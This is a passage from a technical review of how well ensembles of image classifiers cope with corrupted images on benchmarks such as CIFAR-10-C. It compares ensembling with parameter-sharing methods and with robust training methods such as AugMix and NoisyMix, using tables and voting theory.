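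They offer a simple model of why noise is different. Suppose that a linear classifier scores an image $x$ as $w \cdot x$ and predicts one of two classes from the sign. The classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $C$, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. If the images follow a normal distribution, the classifier's clean accuracy is

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sqrt{w^\top C w}}\right)$$

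Adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every pixel raises the variance of the score from $w^\top C w$ to $w^\top C w + s^2 \|w\|^2$. It follows that

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{noisy}}) = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}})}{\sqrt{1 + s^2 \|w\|^2 / w^\top C w}}$$

Classifiers fall on a single line only if they all have the same denominator, which is larger for classifiers that rely on directions in which the images vary little. For example, adding noise of variance 0.3 lowers a classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 96.0% if it relies on a direction with variance 1, but to 84.1% if that direction has variance 0.1.

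When the noise has covariance $s^2 C$ instead, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ for every classifier, and the accuracies fall on a line again. Miller and colleagues checked this with real networks by giving the noise the same covariance as CIFAR-10, which raised $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.93. In natural images, fine detail varies much less than broad shapes do, so two networks with equal clean accuracy can respond very differently to noise if one depends more on fine detail.

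Effective robustness is hard to interpret when the line fits poorly. If the accuracies of ordinary networks on noisy images had a standard deviation of 10 points, their typical distance from the line would be about 1 point with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and about 7.5 points with an $R^2$ of 0.44. An ensemble two points above the line would stand out in the first case but not in the second.

The choice of a single network to match the ensemble is also somewhat arbitrary, because one network with the same clean accuracy might beat the ensemble on noisy images while another loses badly. Measuring how much higher the ensemble lies above the line relating clean and corrupted accuracy than its own members do helps, because this removes any advantage that comes from their architecture. But the result still depends on the slope of the line, which is difficult to estimate from a few networks.

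### A line through two networks

The accuracies from Carter and colleagues show how difficult this is. Their ensemble averages five ResNet-18s, and the single-network accuracies are means over five runs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.52% | 69.44% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 74.14% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.17% | 75.08% |
| Ensemble of ResNet-18s | 96.07% | 77.00% |

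The ensemble cut errors by 19% on clean images and by 8% on corrupted ones. Better single networks can also show a smaller relative gain on corrupted images. Moving from ResNet-20 to ResNet-18 cut errors by 35% on clean images and by 18% on corrupted ones. The ensemble's smaller relative gain therefore doesn't mean that ensembling is unusually weak under corruption.

A line through the two ResNets has a slope of $(75.08 - 69.44)/(95.17 - 92.52) = 2.13$. Its prediction for a single network with the ensemble's clean accuracy is

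$$75.08 + 2.13 \times (96.07 - 95.17) = 77.00$$

The ensemble scored exactly what the line predicts, which would make its effective robustness zero. But VGG16, an ordinary single network, scored 74.1%, while the same line predicts 71.9%. That 2.2-point difference is larger than the 1.9 points of corrupted accuracy that the ensemble gained over its members.

The ensemble's effective robustness depends heavily on which two networks define the line. A line through ResNet-20 and VGG16 predicts 83.7% for the ensemble, which would make its effective robustness −6.7 points. A line through VGG16 and ResNet-18 predicts 75.7%, which would make it +1.3. The scale also matters a little, since a line through the two ResNets on Miller and colleagues' probit axes predicts 77.4%.

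Random variation between training runs adds a standard error of roughly 0.3 points to the original prediction. Accuracy often varies more on shifted images than on clean ones. For Carter and colleagues' ResNet-20, the standard deviation across runs was 0.09 points on clean images and 0.52 on corrupted ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found the same pattern in 1,000 identical ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. After allowing for the limited size of the test sets, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on the main test set and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings.

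So these few data points are consistent with the ensemble doing no better than a more accurate ResNet would, but also with it doing one or two percentage points better or worse. The ensemble has higher clean accuracy than any of the single networks, so every line has to extend beyond its data to reach the ensemble's accuracy. A convincing test would need dozens of single networks, including some with more than 96% clean accuracy, and a separate line for each corruption.

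### Ensembles that share parameters

An ensemble needs memory to store its networks and computation to run them, and a method can reduce one without reducing the other. BatchEnsemble, MIMO and Packed-Ensembles differ in what their members share.

BatchEnsemble gives all members the same weight matrix $W$ and lets each member rescale its rows and columns. Member $i$ uses

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

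where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are short vectors belonging to that member. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, but each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Every member still has to process the image separately, so there is no saving in computation.

MIMO saves computation by making several predictions in a single pass through one network. The network takes several images, with separate input weights and a separate output for each. During training the images are unrelated, so each output must learn to classify its own image and ignore the others. At test time, every input receives the same image, and MIMO averages the outputs.

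Packed-Ensembles splits the channels of one network into separate groups, each of which acts as a member. If a layer has $c$ input and output channels, its cost is proportional to $c^2$. Widening the layer by a factor $\alpha$ and dividing it among $M$ members changes this to

$$M \left(\frac{\alpha c}{M}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha^2}{M}\, c^2$$

With four members and doubled width, each member has half the original number of channels, and the layer needs the same amount of computation as the original. Packed-Ensembles can also split the channels within each member to reduce computation.

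In July 2026, *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* compared these methods with a new one. Members of the new ensemble share all their convolution weights but have their own normalisation layers, which multiply each feature by a number between 0 and 1. A penalty during training encourages members to rely on different features, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly they specialise. The next table gives the computing requirements for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100, with four members in each ensemble. A multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition.

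| Method | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Images per second | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 23.7 | 1.30 | 12,622 | 0.60 |
| MIMO | 24.3 | 1.31 | 12,536 | 0.66 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 14.9 | 1.02 | 6,368 | 1.15 |
| BatchEnsemble | 23.9 | 5.22 | 1,516 | 5.24 |
| Normalisation-based | 24.4 | 5.22 | 3,178 | 2.83 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.8 | 5.22 | 3,156 | 2.42 |

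BatchEnsemble has about a quarter of the deep ensemble's parameters, but in this test it ran at half the speed and took twice as long to train. The normalisation-based ensemble also saves storage rather than computation. Only MIMO runs as fast as a single network. Packed-Ensembles needs fewer multiply-adds than a single network but processes only half as many images per second.

#### Scores under corruption

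On CIFAR-100-C, the paper tested two kinds of convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained transformer. The accuracies for the convolutional ensembles are averages over the five severities. FiLM-Ensemble, an older method, also gives each member its own normalisation settings but has no penalty to keep the members different.

| Method | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, corrupted | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, corrupted |
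|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 83.0% | 64.7% | 80.9% | 52.8% |
| Normalisation-based | 84.4% | 67.5% | 80.8% | 51.5% |
| FiLM-Ensemble | 82.8% | 64.2% | 80.6% | 50.8% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 83.9% | 55.0% | 81.2% | 52.1% |

With WideResNets, the normalisation-based ensemble was 2.8 points more accurate than the deep ensemble on corrupted images. It was also 1.4 points better on clean images, so some of its advantage may come from being more accurate in general. With ResNet-50s, the two had almost the same clean accuracy, and the deep ensemble was 1.3 points better on corrupted images. Independent training therefore isn't always necessary for good accuracy on corrupted images, but sharing most of the weights isn't consistently better. The table of corruption results includes no single convolutional network, so it lacks a comparison with one that uses as much compute as four.

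The paper suggests that sharing features among ensemble members does little harm on corrupted images because the shared features still describe those images fairly well, so members can differ usefully in which features they rely on. It suggests that sharing would probably do more harm on images from unfamiliar classes, where members might need different features altogether.

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) introduced Packed-Ensembles and reports that they had the highest accuracy and lowest calibration error of the methods it compared on CIFAR-100-C. The WideResNet result in the 2026 comparison looks odd, because accuracy fell from 83.9% on clean images to 66.9% at the mildest severity while calibration error improved from 8.9% to 4.3%. The clean scores come from the 2022 work, so the later tests may have used a weaker set of networks. With ResNet-50s, Packed-Ensembles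 came within one percentage point of the deep ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images and was better calibrated at every severity, using about a fifth of the multiply-adds.

Packed-Ensembles is limited, however, because adding members makes each one narrower. In the 2026 tests on clean CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy fell from 81.2% with four members to 74.9% with sixteen, while that of the normalisation-based ensemble rose from 80.8% to 81.6%.

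BatchEnsemble and MIMO don't appear in the corruption tables. The paper cites Zamyatin and colleagues' finding that BatchEnsemble's members make nearly identical predictions at moderate scale. Averaging can gain very little when the members agree this closely. On clean CIFAR-100 images, MIMO beat a single ResNet-50 by 0.7 points but was a point worse than a single WideResNet.

#### Pruned transformers

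Removing parts of a vision transformer is another way to save computation. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, and each layer has several attention heads that determine which patches to combine. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) introduced Hydra Ensembles, which builds its members by removing different heads from copies of one pretrained transformer.

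For ImageNet, they made three copies of the transformer, kept eight of the twelve attention heads per layer in each, and fine-tuned the copies separately. They then merged the copies into one model, keeping the remaining heads separate but averaging the feed-forward weights in each layer. The merged model took 1.07 times as long to run as the original transformer, while a deep ensemble of three took almost three times as long.

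On ImageNet-C, the deep ensemble averaged 57.12% accuracy and the Hydra ensemble about 56.5%, though Hydra was ahead at severities 4 and 5. The gap was larger on clean images, where the deep ensemble reached 82.19% and the two versions of Hydra reached 80.88% and 81.20%. Hydra did well for roughly a third of the running time, and the deep ensemble had the benefit of three separately pretrained networks.

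Gabetni and colleagues also argue that ordinary pruning does more damage on noisy images than on clean ones. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that pruned networks did better than full ones on CIFAR-10-C, but they retrained their networks after each round of pruning. Their results may not contradict Gabetni and colleagues' theoretical argument, which compares a network immediately before and after its weights change. Gabetni and colleagues also assume that pruning moves the weights in a direction that doesn't reduce the loss on noisy images, which is a large part of what they are trying to show.

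*Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (2021) combines ensembling with sparse mixtures of experts, in which each part of an image passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. Under distribution shift, these ensembles tended to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other tested model both used less compute and scored better. The paper also gives some evidence for larger single models, since larger vision transformers tended to have lower calibration error on ImageNet-C.

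### A better network for the same computation

A single network can compete with an ensemble without being larger. Carter and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a random fifth of the pixels missing from each image, and removed pixels in the same way at test time. The network reached 80.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 3.35 points higher than their five-network ensemble, with about a fifth of the computation. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 94.15% compared with 96.07%. Missing pixels look somewhat like impulse noise, so the training may have prepared the network for part of the test.

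Patel and colleagues changed the architecture instead. They removed the last stage of a ResNet-18 and added a second pathway that applies fixed edge filters to a greyscale version of the image, then spreads the result to neighbouring pixels to repair broken outlines. Their network has 63% fewer parameters than the full ResNet-18 and nearly the same clean accuracy. It scored 75.97% on CIFAR-10-C, 5.81 points more than the full ResNet-18.

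Most of the improvement was on noise and blur. Accuracy under glass blur rose from 52.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy in fog fell from 75.6% to 72.0%. So two single networks with equal clean accuracy can differ on corrupted images by far more than the roughly two points that ensembling usually adds. But both networks had only about 86% clean accuracy after their short training. Carter and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 scored 75.08% on the same benchmark, so better training could produce much of the same gain. Patel and colleagues also removed one part of the network while adding another, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

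Pretraining makes a larger difference still. In the 2026 comparison, a single vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of photographs, averaged 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C. The deep ensemble of four WideResNets averaged 64.7% and used more computation, at 23.8 billion multiply-adds per image compared with 16.9 billion for the transformer. These figures exclude the computation used for pretraining, and the WideResNets were trained without the extra photographs. Still, the transformer is a realistic choice for someone who can download a pretrained model. Averaging the predictions of four fine-tuned transformers raised accuracy by 1.2 points but took four times the computation.

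## When combining classifiers does not raise accuracy

Averaging does not guarantee for accuracy what it guarantees for the Brier score, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score. Combining classifiers corrects errors on some images and introduces them on others, and the net effect on accuracy depends on how the members' mistakes overlap.

Suppose three classifiers in an ensemble label the same ten images, and each gets four right. The accuracy of their majority vote depends on how those twelve correct answers are distributed across the images.

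| How the right answers fall | Images with three members right | Two right | One right | None right | Vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| All on the same images | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 40% |
| Mostly alone | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% |

A majority vote of three classifiers needs two right answers to classify an image correctly, so for a given number of right answers, it is most accurate when exactly two members are right on the same image. If all three members are right on the same four images and wrong on the rest, the vote is only as accurate as each member. If each member is right on four images but eight of the twelve right answers are on images where the other two members are wrong, the right member is outvoted on those eight images, and the vote is half as accurate as each member.

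The 20% assumes that the two wrong members name the same class. With ten classes, they could instead name different ones. Each of those eight images would then be a three-way tie, and breaking ties at random would give an expected accuracy of about 47%.

### When a vote is sure to help

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim et al., 2023) traces the idea of ensembling back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors decide independently and each is right more than half the time, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right. With three independent jurors, the majority is right 65% of the time if each juror is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

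Networks trained on the same images don't make independent mistakes. Without independence, the only general guarantee is that the vote's error rate is at most twice the members' average. The vote can only be wrong when at least half of the members are, so if their average error is 5%, the vote is wrong on at most 10% of images. The vote can reach this limit. If 50 of 101 classifiers are perfect and the other 51 all fail on the same 10% of images, the average error is about 5% and the vote's error is 10%.

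Theisen and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call competence. Let $W$ be the share of members that misclassify a given image. An ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and ½,

$$P\big(t \le W < \tfrac12\big) \ge P\big(\tfrac12 \le W \le 1-t\big)$$

For example, if $t = 0.4$, images that 40 to 50% of the members get wrong must be at least as common as images that 50 to 60% get wrong.

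They prove that a competent ensemble's vote is never less accurate than its members are on average. If 40% of the members are wrong about an image, the vote is right, so its error is 0.4 lower than the members' average. If 60% are wrong, the vote may be wrong too, which would make its error 0.4 higher. Competence ensures that the reductions in error total at least as much as the increases. In the ten-image example, only the arrangement in pairs is competent. Competence is sufficient but not necessary, because the vote is also no less accurate than the average member when every member is right about the same images.

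An ensemble with an even number of members can fail the condition merely because of ties. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantee still holds under a slightly weaker condition if a fixed rule breaks the ties. These results apply to voting; when an ensemble averages probabilities, one confident member can also outweigh two less confident ones.

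#### How much a vote can help

The size of the gain depends on how much the members disagree relative to how often they are wrong. Write $\bar L$ for the members' average error rate and $\bar D$ for the chance that two members, drawn at random with replacement, name different classes. Theisen and colleagues compare two ratios, the ensemble improvement rate (EIR) and the disagreement-error ratio (DER):

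$$\text{EIR} = \frac{\bar L - L_{\text{vote}}}{\bar L}, \qquad \text{DER} = \frac{\bar D}{\bar L}$$

For a competent ensemble and $K$ classes, they prove that

$$\text{DER} \;\ge\; \text{EIR} \;\ge\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

The upper limit holds because a vote can't correct an error made by a member that agrees with it. For ten classes, the lower limit is $1.8\,\text{DER} - 2.6$, which is positive only when the DER exceeds about 1.44.

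Disagreement alone doesn't make a vote accurate. In the ten-image example, if wrong members always name the same class, the DER is 0.44 when the right answers fall in pairs, and voting cuts the error rate by a third. The members disagree more when the right answers mostly stand alone, with a DER of 0.74, but voting then raises the error rate by a third. The lower limit doesn't apply to this second arrangement because it isn't competent.

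In real ensembles the two ratios rose together, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. For CIFAR-10, Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-18s with many combinations of width and batch size. All the ensembles with a DER below 1 consisted of networks that made no errors on their training images. These networks also gained distinctly less from voting than networks that did make training errors. The DER could be high for networks only just able to fit the training data, then fall quickly as the networks became more capable.

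Their other experiments gave similar results. Ensembles of 25 BERT language models, fine-tuned on small datasets, had a DER below 1 on all seven tasks and gained little accuracy. Random forests are an exception. A decision tree stops growing once it fits its training data, so extra capacity can't make the trees more alike.

Most networks in the CIFAR-10 studies have enough capacity to fit the training set, which is probably one reason ensembling them usually removes only a modest share of errors. Abe and colleagues found that training large networks to disagree usually made their ensembles worse.

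### Competence and disagreement under corruption

Theisen and colleagues also checked ResNet-18 ensembles on a subset of CIFAR-10-C and found them competent in every case they plotted. But competence can't hold under every corruption, because at $t = 0$ it requires a majority of members to be right on at least half of the images, which is impossible if the members' average accuracy is below 25%.

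Heavy noise can push accuracy below that. Kuzin, Isupova and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Deep Ensembles by Estimating Confusion Matrices*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs and averaged them in groups of three. Under Gaussian noise, the ensembles' accuracy fell from 67.4% at severity 1 to 26.1% at severity 3 and 19.3% at severity 5. They don't report the members' accuracies for each corruption, but if the members were no better than the ensembles, competence failed at severities 4 and 5. Voting could still help at those severities, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it won't lower accuracy.

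Corruption can also shrink the gain by raising errors faster than disagreement. In the experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues, a single network's error rate was 7.5 times as high at severity 5 as on clean images, while the divergence among ensemble members was only 4.8 times as high. This is only a rough check, because their divergence measure isn't the disagreement rate in the theorem, but the result is consistent with ensembling removing a much smaller share of errors at severity 5.

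The ratio of disagreement to error may change less under some corruptions. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) compares 171 pairs of models and finds that, for fog, the same line describes how disagreement and error each change from clean to corrupted images. Models that disagree about as often as they err on clean images would then do so in fog too. The paper forecasts accuracy only for corruptions where clean disagreement closely predicts corrupted disagreement, so it provides little evidence about corruptions where that relationship is weaker.

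No published table seems to give an ordinary deep ensemble's gain over its own members for each type and severity of corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Sakai and colleagues report average gains by severity, all of them positive, but an average could hide a loss on one type of corruption. Adding members sometimes helps very little. On CIFAR-100 images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, Kuzin and colleagues' ensemble of wide residual networks reached 11.6% accuracy with three members, 12.1% with five and 12.4% with ten, so the seven extra networks removed less than 1% of the errors. Diffenderfer and colleagues' mixed ensemble did worse than its AugMix member on contrast and fog.

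#### Members that are too similar or too weak

BatchEnsemble is close to the case where all members are right on the same images. At severity 5, Zamyatin and colleagues' four-member BatchEnsemble reached 54.7% accuracy, about one point below a single network, a difference within the error bars. Its members' divergence was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for independent networks.

To see why, Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and hardly ever disagreed, even on corrupted or unfamiliar images. Zamyatin and colleagues note that the paper that introduced BatchEnsemble used wider and deeper networks and trained them for much longer, which may explain its better results.

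An ensemble can also be more accurate than its members but less accurate than a single better network. In a set of CIFAR-10-C results in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, a single ordinary network scored 68.9% and a deep ensemble 73.3%. Monte Carlo dropout scored only 62.9%, although it averages many passes. Combining several dropout networks raised this by 3.7 points to 66.6%, which is still 2.3 points below the single ordinary network.

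Sakai and colleagues report a similar case on clean images. One of their noisy, retrained copies of an EfficientNet reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ten combined reached 91.2%, but an EfficientNet trained normally reached 91.9%.

### Whether members choose the same wrong class

Two members of an ensemble disagree when only one is right, or when both are wrong and predict different classes. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measures how often only one of two models is right and calls this error inconsistency. On those images, averaging gives the right answer if the correct model is the more confident one. When both models are wrong, their average is usually wrong too.

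Kim and colleagues separate these two kinds of disagreement. The chance that two randomly drawn members are both wrong about an image is

$$J = \bar L - \tfrac12 \bar D + \tfrac12 Q$$

where $Q$ is the chance that both are wrong but name different classes. Disagreement between two wrong members raises $\bar D$ and $Q$ equally, so it leaves $J$ unchanged.

Kim and colleagues define an ensemble's polarization as the share of images on which more than half of the members are wrong, divided by $J$, the average share of images that two randomly chosen members both get wrong. Polarization was close to 4/3 for several architectures, on both CIFAR-10 and the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1. At that value, the majority is wrong less often than the average member only if a second member fails on less than three-quarters of the images that the first gets wrong. Even members with independent errors don't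 satisfy this condition when their average error is above 75%. The study didn't test CIFAR-10-C, and polarization could be different there.

An ensemble can predict the right class even when most members are wrong, if the wrong votes are split among several classes. Kim and colleagues expect wrong predictions to concentrate on a few labels, because a reasonable network might mistake a dog for another animal but not for a car. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members predict the same wrong class on CIFAR-10-C.

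The calibration errors in Kuzin and colleagues' tables suggest indirectly that ensemble members often gave much of their probability to the same wrong class. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, their three-network ensembles were right on 19.3% of images and had a calibration error of 53.8%. If the ensembles were overconfident throughout, as seems likely at this accuracy, their mean confidence was about 73%. Even if they were 100% confident on every image they got right, their confidence on the images they got wrong must have averaged at least 67%. If the three networks had each been certain of a different class, that average would have been only 33%.

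The same calculation gives at least 63% for shot noise and 56% for glass blur. For defocus blur and impulse noise it gives 39% and 36%, which one very confident member could nearly produce alone. The members therefore seem to converge on wrong classes under some kinds of noise and blur, but these figures don't show that they always do. On the noisy CIFAR-100 images, ten networks together still gave an average of at least 45% to one wrong class out of a hundred. Adding members of the same kind can't do much about mistakes that most of them share.

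### A shortcut that every member learns

The effect of a weakness shared by ensemble members is easier to see when the researcher has introduced it deliberately. Hidayat, at Delft University of Technology, put handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds that identified the digit in training but were paired with the wrong digits at test time. Using fewer backgrounds per digit makes this shortcut easier to learn, because a few photographs are easier to memorise than many.

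With eight backgrounds per digit, eight members raised accuracy by 17 points, and most of that gain came from the second member. Hidayat also found that the share of predictions matching the digit paired with the background in training fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. The members had evidently learned the shortcut to different degrees or in different places, so averaging could cancel part of it.

With four backgrounds, combining eight networks raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With the fewest backgrounds, nearly every prediction followed the background, and averaging didn't fix this. The digits were readable, since a network trained without backgrounds reached about 94% accuracy, but averaging can't recover the digit if none of the networks' predictions depend on it. With 32 or more backgrounds, single networks were already above 91%, so combining them could add little.

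These results are for networks trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, accuracy was about 38% for one network and 37% for eight, again with eight backgrounds, as calculated from the differences that Hidayat reports. Ensembling added at most 5.3 points with this loss, and that was with sixteen backgrounds.

Hidayat also tested the networks on unseen backgrounds. With four backgrounds per digit in training, combining eight networks raised accuracy from 45.7% to 67.6%, a far larger gain than with the reassigned backgrounds. This may be because a familiar background pushes every network towards the same wrong digit, while an unfamiliar one doesn't favour any particular wrong digit. However, the unseen photographs also differ in other ways, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

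This experiment tests a planted shortcut rather than corruption, so its percentages don't carry over to CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks may also depend less on one shared cue, if Carter and colleagues are right that separately trained networks use different pixels. The experiment still shows that the benefit of adding members can shrink from large to nothing as more members share a weakness.

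### Weighting members by their typical mistakes

An ordinary average gives every member equal weight for every class. If one network often mistakes cats for dogs and another seldom does, it makes sense to give the second more weight when it predicts "dog". A confusion matrix records how often a classifier predicts each class for images of each true class. Computing one normally requires labels, which aren't available for new corrupted images.

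Kuzin and colleagues estimate each member's confusion matrix without true labels, using Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which researchers now use to combine answers from crowds of human labellers. The algorithm starts with the ensemble's average predictions as provisional labels. It estimates the matrices from these labels, uses the matrices to revise the labels, and repeats the two steps about a hundred times for CIFAR-10.

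The original method uses only each labeller's chosen class. The new version, Soft Dawid Skene, uses all the probabilities. Let $c_i^{(k)}$ be member $k$'s probabilities for image $i$, and $\nu_j$ the estimated frequency of class $j$. The support for class $j$ is then

$$\log \nu_j + \sum_{k} \log \text{Dir}\big(c_i^{(k)};\, \pi_j^{(k)}\big)$$

Dir is the density of the Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of probabilities are. Its parameters $\pi_j^{(k)}$ describe what member $k$ tends to predict when the true class is $j$.

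Soft Dawid Skene can return a class that no member ranked first. For one brightened CIFAR-100 image, the three members chose three different wrong classes, and the ordinary average gave the same class as the most confident member. Soft Dawid Skene returned the right class because the members' answers matched the mistakes these networks seemed to make on images of that class.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10-C for the same three-network ensembles, combined by averaging or by the new rule.

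| Corruption | Averaging, severity 1 | New rule, severity 1 | Averaging, severity 5 | New rule, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 67.4% | 68.9% | 19.3% | 19.5% |
| Shot noise | 79.7% | 80.7% | 24.2% | 24.6% |
| Impulse noise | 78.6% | 79.3% | 25.7% | 25.9% |
| Defocus blur | 94.5% | 94.6% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Glass blur | 48.5% | 49.7% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Motion blur | 90.7% | 90.9% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
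| Zoom blur | 87.7% | 88.1% | 58.0% | 59.6% |
| Snow | 89.0% | 89.2% | 72.9% | 73.9% |

The new rule is at least slightly more accurate in every row, with gains of up to about 1.5 points. It barely raises accuracy under the heaviest noise, where the members are least accurate. Calibration improved more, though calibration error under Gaussian noise at severity 5 only fell from 53.8% to 46.9%.

Elaborate weighting can also lower accuracy. Bayesian classifier combination, a related method that uses only the members' chosen classes, scored 51.4% under zoom blur at severity 5, which was 6.6 points below plain averaging.

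These gains may also be slightly overstated. Kuzin and colleagues chose some settings by hand after comparing accuracy and the three probability scores, which requires labels even though the algorithm doesn't. The method also needs a large set of test images to estimate the confusion matrices. A CIFAR-10-C file with a single corruption easily provides such a set, but a camera in changing weather might not.

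The formula sums over members, which assumes that their mistakes are independent once the true class is known. Kuzin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for identical architectures trained on the same data, and expect larger gains from less correlated members. If all three networks classify noisy cats as frogs, the provisional labels will also be "frog", and the estimated confusion matrices will count those answers as correct. Without true labels or a member that behaves differently, the algorithm has little evidence that the consensus is wrong. On CIFAR-100 under Gaussian noise at severity 3, the new rule had the same accuracy as averaging at every ensemble size from three to ten.

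## What ensembling adds to models already trained for corruption

Averaging several ordinary networks typically adds about two points of accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while changing how a single network trains can add fifteen or more. Carter and colleagues cut a ResNet-18's error on corrupted images from 24.9% to 23.0% with an ensemble of five, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues cut a WideResNet's from 26.9% to 11.2% with AugMix. Anyone who needs accuracy on corrupted images would therefore probably change the training first, then consider what an ensemble adds.

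### Training one network to cope with damage

The simplest of these changes is input dropout, in which Carter and colleagues hid a random fifth of the pixels. Any given pixel may be missing, so the network presumably learns to use more of them.

| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, input dropout | Corrupted, ordinary | Corrupted, input dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.52% | 91.02% | 69.44% | 75.46% |
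| ResNet-18 | 95.17% | 94.15% | 75.08% | 80.35% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 91.09% | 74.14% | 80.43% |

All three networks gained five or six points on corrupted images and lost between 1.0 and 2.6 points on clean ones. VGG16 with input dropout has lower clean accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-20, yet it is 11 points better on corrupted images.

#### AugMix

AugMix alters the training images more elaborately. For each image $x$, the procedure is:

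1. Draw three chains of operations, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. Each chain has one to three random operations, such as rotating, shearing or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels).
2. Apply each chain to $x$ and blend the three results, using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to one.
3. Blend the outcome with the original image, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

The altered image is therefore

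$$x_{\text{aug}} = m\,x + (1-m) \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Blending the outputs of several short chains with the original image gives a lot of variety while usually keeping the object visible.

AugMix also changes the loss. The network processes the original image and two altered versions of it, giving predictions $p$, $p'$ and $p''$, and training minimises

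$$\mathcal{L}(p, y) + \lambda\, \text{JS}(p;\, p';\, p'')$$

The first term of AugMix's loss is the ordinary classification loss on the original image. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which trains the network to make similar predictions for several versions of an image. Zamyatin and colleagues used the same divergence to measure disagreement among ensemble members.

AugMix training passes every image through the network three times, so it takes roughly three times the computation of ordinary training. Training an ensemble of three takes about as much, but the AugMix network needs no extra computation at test time.

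Hendrycks and colleagues tested the components of their method separately on a WideResNet. Applying random operations without blending cut the error on corrupted images from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding the consistency term cut it to 14.7%. Blending without the consistency term gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the training images.

Across four architectures, average error on corrupted images fell from 29.0% to 12.5%, while average error on clean images fell only from 5.4% to 5.1%. Better clean accuracy can't explain an improvement that large, so this is the kind of effective robustness that sceptics couldn't find in ensembles of ordinary networks.

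#### Mixup and NoisyMix

Mixup blends two different training images, along with their labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda) x', \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) y'$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, $x$ is a cat and $x'$ is a dog, the network receives an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, and is trained to give those classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Training draws a new $\lambda$ at random for each blend.

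Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, extended this by adding noise to the blends, and by blending the features inside the network as well as the pixels. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, then combined their method with AugMix. For a pair of training images $x$ and $x'$, NoisyMix works as follows:

1. Make AugMix versions of both images.
2. Blend $x$ with $x'$, and blend their AugMix versions using the same $\lambda$. This can happen at the pixels or at a hidden layer.
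3. Add noise to both blends. Part of the noise multiplies the values and part is simply added to them.
4. Train the network to predict the blended label from the blend of the originals, with a Jensen–Shannon penalty if its prediction for the AugMix blend differs.

Erichson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times with each method. The table also includes CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another.

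| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 73.8% |
| CutMix | 96.5% | 73.0% |
| Mixup | 95.8% | 80.4% |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| AugMix | 95.5% | 88.8% |
| NoisyMix | 95.3% | 91.2% |

The ordinary network and the NoisyMix network have the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy on corrupted images differs by 17.4 points. CutMix has the highest clean accuracy in the table and the lowest corrupted accuracy. Clean accuracy is therefore not a fair guide to corrupted accuracy across these methods, though it may be one among networks with ordinary training.

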